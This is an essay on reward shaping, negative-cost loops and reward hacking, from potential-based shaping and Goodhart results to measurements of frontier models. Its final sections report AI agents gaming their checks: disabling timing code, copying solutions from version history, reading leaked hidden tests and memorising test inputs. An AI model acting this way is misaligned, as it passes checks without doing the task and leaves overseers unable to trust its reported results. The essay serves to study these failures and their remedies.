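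Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from s to s′, add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The policies that are optimal with the bonus are then exactly those that are optimal without it.

To see why, follow any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted bonuses of the first T steps add up to

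[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If γ is below one and there are finitely many states, the term with γ^T shrinks to zero. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Since the value of every policy from a given state changes by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, points out that this protects near-optimal policies too.

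With γ = 1, the bonuses over the first T steps add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). A cycle starts and ends in the same state, so its bonuses sum to zero and cannot create or remove a loop that earns net reward. Johnson's change of costs has the same property because it uses the same formula, with h as the potential.

With γ below one, a loop can earn a positive bonus at every step without changing which policy is best. If γ is 0.99 and a state has a potential of −100, staying there earns a bonus of −99 + 100 = 1 per step. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Every other policy gains the same 100 from that state.

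For γ = 1, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually ends. The one-state example with a free loop and an exit that costs 5 shows why. Without the bonus, looping forever is better because its total reward is 0, while leaving totals −5. If the potential is −6 in that state and 0 at the goal, the loop's bonus is 0 and the exit's is 6, so leaving totals 1 and becomes the best choice. The bonus preserves the ranking of policies that stop, but it can change whether stopping is better than going on forever.

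Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment. For γ = 1, this is because a bonus that isn't a difference of potentials gives different totals, say 5 and 3, to two possible routes between some pair of states. If the second route is better by 1 under the original reward, adding the bonus makes the first look better by 1. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

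The theorem leaves the choice of Φ open. Klassen notes that each state's optimal value would be an ideal potential, since every state would then have an optimal value of zero and learning would be easy. Designers don't know those values in advance, so they estimate them. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each step costs 1 and moves go in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. They roughly estimated the remaining cost as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

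### A circuit with three states

Suppose an agent can go from A to B and from B to C. From C it can either enter the goal, for a reward of 100, or go back to A. All other moves give a reward of −1. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the moves from A to B and from B to C, since both lead towards the goal. The corrected version of this bonus uses potentials of −6 at A, −3 at B, and 0 at C and the goal, with γ = 1.

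| Move or route | Original reward | With the naive bonus | With the corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C back to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One lap, from A back to A | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| From A straight to the goal | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Ten laps, then the goal | 68 | 134 | 74 |

Under the naive bonus, each lap earns 3, so the agent maximizes its reward by never entering the goal. The corrected bonus adds the same 6 on the way to C but subtracts it when the agent returns to A. Every route from A to the goal is then worth 6 more than it was with no bonus, and each lap loses as much reward as it originally did.

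A naive bonus below 1.5 per move would also have been safe here, because a lap would still lose reward. But to find that limit, the designer would need to know how much reward every loop loses without the bonus. Discounting might hide the mistake. At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 102 and circling forever about 101, so the agent still goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, circling forever is worth about 1,001 and going straight to the goal only about 104.

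### Penalties that make failure attractive

Charging for every step discourages loops, but too high a charge can make a quick failure better than a slow success. Suppose a goal worth G is n steps away, and a pit that ends the episode with a loss of D is m steps away, where m is smaller than n. With a penalty of p per step and no discounting, the pit is the better choice if

−D − mp > G − np, or p > (G + D)/(n − m).

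If the goal gives a reward of 10 and is eight steps away, while the pit gives a reward of −10 and is four steps away, falling into the pit yields the higher total once the penalty per step exceeds 20/4 = 5. At a penalty of 6, reaching the goal totals −38 and falling into the pit totals −34.

The threshold can be much lower for an agent that hasn't yet learned the way to the goal. If it would otherwise wander for 50 steps and find nothing, the pit is better once 50p exceeds 10 + 4p, which means a penalty above about 0.22.

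*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports this kind of failure in small grid games adapted for language models. In Island Navigation, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters the water. After reinforcement learning, the smaller models headed for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook water for the goal, and that training reinforced the mistake because short episodes collected fewer step penalties than long, aimless ones. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to reach the goal in one run but not in others.

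An agent that ends an episode badly may not be following the rewards correctly. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise on a grid with a pit four steps from the start and a goal eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the default step penalty, the pit becomes optimal only if its reward is above 7.774. A goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.1 for every step before the last would produce this figure. Raising that penalty to 1 would lower the threshold to about 4.4.

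When the pit's reward was 5, well below the threshold, the agent still ended in the pit in all ten runs because it kept falling in before it could discover the goal. The agent's behaviour looks the same whether the reward is above or below the threshold, so students in the exercise compare the learned policy with the optimal one from value iteration.

A robot-arm experiment in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) may be another example. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and an arm trained without an extra safety term came to collide every time. The paper doesn't identify the cause. The default penalties are 0.2 for a collision and 0.05 per step, so if the preliminary runs used these, a collision was penalized no more than four further steps. In the final version, the arm passes through the pillars and receives a 0.2 penalty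 for every step inside one, so a collision no longer ends the episode.

### Repeated actions in recent agents

Çağatan and Zhao also tested a simple boat race, in which the agent receives reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. A hidden score measures progress round the track. GPT-5-mini, without training on the game, sometimes stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the same tile's reward, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. The prompt didn't include the aim of the game, which may partly explain this. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

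They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. All four learned the same back-and-forth loop. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero. The largest model's run stopped before it had fully settled.

But the loop didn't clearly earn more reward than racing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training on the game, averaged a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The trained models found the loop first and never tried a full lap, so their failure is more like the ties between equally good plans than the CoastRunners case, where circling scored more than finishing.

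Agents also repeat actions that earn nothing if those actions cost nothing. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a language model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward measured only the share of the necessary calls that the model made, so it did not penalize extra calls or a failure to answer. After 100 training steps, the model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half of those calls were to a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts the model ran out of calls before answering.

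Three other versions also lowered the reward for unnecessary calls. The models then made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls on average, and every attempt ended with an answer. One of these versions based the reduction only on which tools the model had used, so calling the same tool again carried no extra penalty, yet only 0.6% of calls were repeats. A zero-cost loop therefore doesn't always trap a learner. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) reports that a search agent trained without rewards for its behaviour spammed tool calls in a similar way.

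*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) varied the cost of a useless action. Its agents had to solve a grid puzzle with a locked door, but they could also press a button that tampered with their own reward. It tested each cost in 20 training runs.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Median presses per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.010 |
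| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.000 |

On a smaller grid, the optimal policy changes at a calculated penalty of 0.0114 per press, which lies between the two penalties where the results changed most. With a penalty of 0.1, agents in seven of the runs still pressed the button at least once per episode, and learning was slower than with a penalty of 1.

Language models rewarded for individual reasoning steps can earn more by writing more steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it wrote the same critique over and over, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps that earn partial credit. It subtracts 0.3 from the reward when the reasoning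 is circular and doesn't reach the exact answer.

Adding steps can increase the reward even if the total reward has a limit. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of the reward was the share of steps that a grader marked as correct. For a solution with two correct steps and one wrong one, this part of the reward is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. Splitting each correct step into nine raises it to 0.4 × 18/19, or about 0.38, without correcting the mistake. More splitting brings it ever closer to 0.4, so there is no best number of steps. The models learned to split simple operations in this way. Under another reward, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step.

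A cap on the bonus limits the gain from repetition. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a model 0.1 for each round of tool calls, up to a total of 1. From the eleventh round on, the model earns no bonus but also gets no penalty, so a zero-cost loop remains. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) deals with agents that could rerun the same test command to make it look as if they were repeatedly attempting a fix. Its additional checks give a step either 0 or −1, so they can penalise repetition without adding a new way to earn reward.

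*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes scoring a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. When the scores were summed, its models produced more "thinking" steps, which scored highly, and fewer actual solution steps. Adding a step can't raise the lowest score, so padding a solution earns no extra reward.

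## Where exploiting a proxy objective resembles a cost-lowering loop, and where it does not

The boat that circled for points and the models that split simple operations into many steps both raised a proxy objective, a measurable score that an agent optimises in place of what its designer wants. Researchers call this reward hacking. It resembles a driver repeating a negative-cost cycle, and the resemblance amounts to an argument with four premises:

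- Omission: the score leaves out something that matters to the designer.
- Conflict: some behaviour raises the score while harming what the score leaves out.
- No limit: the agent can repeat or intensify this behaviour indefinitely.
- No charge: the score contains no cost that would eventually make the behaviour unprofitable.

If all four premises hold (no limit, no charge, omission and conflict), the agent always gains by repeating the same behaviour, and a better optimiser does more harm. A loop that costs −1 satisfies the premises of no limit and no charge. Omission and conflict have no counterpart in a planning problem, because the planner treats its costs as all that matters.

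Even if all four premises hold, the harm may stop growing. The boat's score kept rising as it circled, but the race was as thoroughly lost after ten circles as after a thousand. Harm is unlimited only if each repetition does further damage and the total eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

### When a score covers only some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which the harm does grow like this. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and human utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot is given a score that covers only some of the attributes, and it maximizes that score.

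Optimising the score pushes utility below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and three conditions hold. First, each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use. Second, one more unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Third, the utility gained per unit of resources never increases as an attribute grows, and it approaches zero. The result holds whichever attributes the score covers and whatever method the robot uses.

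Suppose two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 2. Utility is −(1/2)^x − (1/2)^y, but the score is x alone.

| x (the score) | y (omitted) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.13 |
| 5 | −3 | −8.03 |
| 12 | −10 | −1,024 |

At first the robot helps, because x is scarce. After (1, 1) it does harm, and eventually each further unit of x roughly doubles the loss. The score still rises by 1 with each unit, as it would with each pass through a loop that costs −1. But the robot never returns to an earlier state, so its plan contains no cycle, just as the trader's plan contained none when his state included his money.

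Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that every attribute has a lowest possible value. If y can't fall below −3, the score can't exceed 5 and utility can't fall below about −8. So in any one world, the harm is finite and the robot has a best plan. They prove that the harm exceeds any given amount if the lowest value is low enough, which is a weaker claim than that it grows forever.

The harm also depends on the conflict premise. If utility were 2x + y, each unit moved from y to x would raise utility by 1, so optimizing the incomplete score would do no harm. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

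"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is the sum of the attributes, so the best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality, the optimum has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Utility falls to about 14.1, so the loss is limited.

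### Scores that rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study the conflict premise by itself. They call a score and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have those two cleaned. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, even though the score omits the kitchen. A higher score requires cleaning at least one more counted room, and cleaning the kitchen can at most make up the difference.

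This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with certainty scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning both the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.9, and neither otherwise, scores 0.9 but is worth 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can choose any stationary policy, including random ones, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. The proof is short for agents that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the score and the true reward both run from 0 to 100 and agree on the best and worst policies, but some other policy scores 70 and is truly worth 40. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst otherwise averages 55 on both measures, so the score ranks this mixture below the other policy even though the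 true reward ranks it above. The proof for stationary policies is longer because they can't depend on an earlier toss.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the score. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies avoids it, because a useful unhackable score then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this finite case by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line, where each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state.

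A score is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies, including policies the agent would never consider. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so a low score for doing so would hardly matter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition too restrictive and counts a result as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below a threshold, such as the true reward of an available reference policy. The 2022 theorem therefore shows that some conflict almost always exists, but not that it is large. It also doesn't support the premise that the total has no limit, because every total is finite when there are finitely many states and the discount factor is below one.

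### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens in small artificial environments. They optimised imperfect scores with increasing strength, and in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments the true reward first rose and then fell.

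Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are discounted counts of how often it takes each action in each state, and together the policies fill a solid with flat faces. The score and the true reward each increase fastest in some direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the score's direction at first raises both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This fall in true reward is finite because the solid has a finite size, and it involves no loop.

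El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of a score is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how common extreme errors in the score are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation goes from useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to errors that aren't independent of the goal.

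Harm can also be disastrous without being unlimited. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that the true reward always lies between −1 and 1 and that some policy maximises the proxy score. They prove that, under further conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed score based on outcomes still does worse than a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score might rearrange the world. To prevent this, the designer would have to build an impractical amount of information into the score. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and their theorem concerns far more capable agents.

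### Objections to the comparison

A negative-cost cycle may be a real gain, in which case the costs leave out nothing that matters and don't conflict with the true goal. If a depot really pays a driver 2 for crates that cost him 1, and he wants only money, he is right to keep trading. His plan is a mistake only if someone wanted the delivery and the costs don't include its value.

A zero-cost loop doesn't satisfy the conflict premise either, because repeating it doesn't raise the score. The chemistry model that used up its tool calls before answering got no reward or penalty for the extra calls. Failing to penalize extra calls is a different fault from rewarding them.

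In some cases, the gain from exploiting a proxy is limited. An agent that copies the answer to a test passes once, and copying it again adds nothing. But some proxy exploitation is a loop. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a final goal gives a reward of M, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The score mistakenly adds M/20 for every step at an intermediate goal. If M is 100 and each visit to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 5. The best policy for the score is to stay at the intermediate goal forever, as in a negative-cost cycle.

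If a designer penalises the behaviour, the assumption that it carries no penalty no longer holds. In the grid puzzle where agents could tamper with their reward by pressing a button, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to deter them, but the puzzle's designers knew which button to penalise.

A more basic difference is that Bellman–Ford can prove from the planner's own model that a negative cycle exists, while an agent that learns only from rewards has no similar test for a mismatch with its designer's wishes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows why. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one world, the agent observes the true reward. In another, the true reward is 1 minus what it observes. The agent's observations are the same in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore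 add up to 1 per step, and if it earns 90 in 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. To tell the two worlds apart, the agent needs information from outside the reward, such as human demonstrations or a set of states where the designer has checked that the reward is correct.

A planner's test for cycles also depends on an accurate model. In the casual job example, a driver who slightly overestimated the chance of payment could keep taking jobs at a loss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this model exploitation. It proves that, for large sets of policies, any two models of the world rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they agree on every ranking or all policies are equally good under one of them. The driver can discover his error by counting his payments, but an agent can't learn what its designer wanted by counting its rewards.

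### How the remedies compare

A cap on the total gain gives the crate trader a finite best plan, although he may still put off the delivery. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests caps in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a score learned from people's choices between responses. Lowering the cap reduced the score but raised the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beat another. A cap removes the incentive to push the score to extremes, but below the cap the agent can still gain by doing the wrong thing.

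The two problems differ more in how a step limit affects them. Any step limit gives a planner a finite best plan. With a proxy objective, the outcome also depends on where the agent stops. In the example with x and y, a robot that starts from (0, 2) and stops at x = 1 has done as much good as possible, but one that stops at x = 3 has made matters worse than if it had never started. Marklund and colleagues similarly prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, while too much capability leads to catastrophe.

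Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop optimising, based on an assumed upper limit on the angle between the score and the true reward. If that limit is 30 degrees, optimisation stops when the score's rate of increase falls below half of its maximum, because the sine of 30 degrees is ½. The rule provably prevents a fall in the true reward if the actual angle is within the limit, but not if it is larger. It prevented a fall in all their experiments, but stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

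Designers can also penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy. Training from human feedback usually does this with the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raising the weight of this penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and improved the win rate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail if extreme errors in the score are too common.

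Suppose the reference policy has probability 1/t² of giving a response whose score is too high by more than t. A new policy that gives such responses with probability 10/t raises the expected score by at least about 10. The table compares this with a case where extreme errors are much rarer.

| Size of error, t | New probability | KL divergence if the old probability is 1/t² | KL divergence if the old probability is e^(−t) |
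|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10 |

When extreme errors are common, the agent can keep the same gain while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The penalty then fails for much the same reason that a per-step charge fails when it is smaller than a cycle's average gain. The agent gets a high score, but its true utility stays about the same as the reference policy's and does not keep falling. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if extreme errors are rare and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. They tested two reward models, which appeared to have few extreme scores, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

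Correcting the objective corresponds to adding a missing fact to the state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a human replace the score at regular intervals with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough within each interval, utility rises over every interval until the most important attributes matter equally. In the example, the human would start with x as the score and switch the robot off at (1, 1).

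They also consider a robot that keeps every omitted attribute constant. It can do no harm, but it can use only spare resources. From (0, 1) it could raise x to 1, while from (0, 2) it could do nothing. Combining this restriction with regularly changing the score leads to the best possible state, although the robot would somehow have to avoid affecting attributes that nobody had told it about.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a score. It proves a more modest guarantee that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected score does at least as well on the true objective as a reference policy.

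### Measurements from AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Most measured reward hacking in recent AI systems consists of single acts. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives examples from OpenAI's o3 model. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program. Its program found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. There was hardly any limit to the apparent speed, but o3 achieved it in one step rather than by repeating an action.

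METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of tasks whose scores can't exceed 1. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, because the tasks were harder, or because the surrounding software was different. The comparison therefore doesn't show that capping scores prevents reward hacking.

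The o3 results also complicate the point about detection. A language model learns about people's wishes from text as well as from rewards. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, it answered no every time. In that case, o3 could recognise the mismatch but exploited the score anyway.

Rates vary widely across other tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that GPT-5 reward hacked on 0.7% of unambiguous programming problems. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against combining such figures into one rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another.

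In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents as they kept optimising their work on 30 projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger for bigger projects, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Further search didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

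This resembles a score that keeps improving while what it omits gets worse, but the gap can't exceed 100 points. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what we'd expect from the argument. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent clearly exploited the tests by writing a 2,900-line table of memorised inputs, but an agent whose features don't work together may just have written bad software.

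*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents passed in 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. The table shows the results for SWEBench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. It counts a task if at least one passing run contained confirmed reward hacking.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
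|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of these agents found the correct solution in the project's version history and copied it. For both companies, the exploitation rate rose steeply and then fell, so greater capability didn't always bring more exploitation. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but this explains little of the fall, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to the version history and the internet may have differed between runs.

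None of these measurements shows exploitation that grows without limit, but most of them couldn't, because their scores are pass/fail or percentages, which have a maximum. The clearest evidence of repetition comes from training, where models split their steps to earn more reward, but that reward was also capped.

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks. In one, three models had passed by downloading a published description of a robot arm they were supposed to reconstruct. After a patch blocked internet access, each model tried three more times, and the only pass was a legitimate one by Fable 5. In another task, a patch removed the solution from the version history, and the recorded exploit failed when repeated. But the patch had left a copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After Luo and colleagues deleted the copy, no agent reached the protected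 material in further attempts. A planner that changes a cost can run Bellman–Ford again to prove that no negative cycle remains. New attempts by agents can reveal another way to exploit a benchmark, but they can't prove that none is left.
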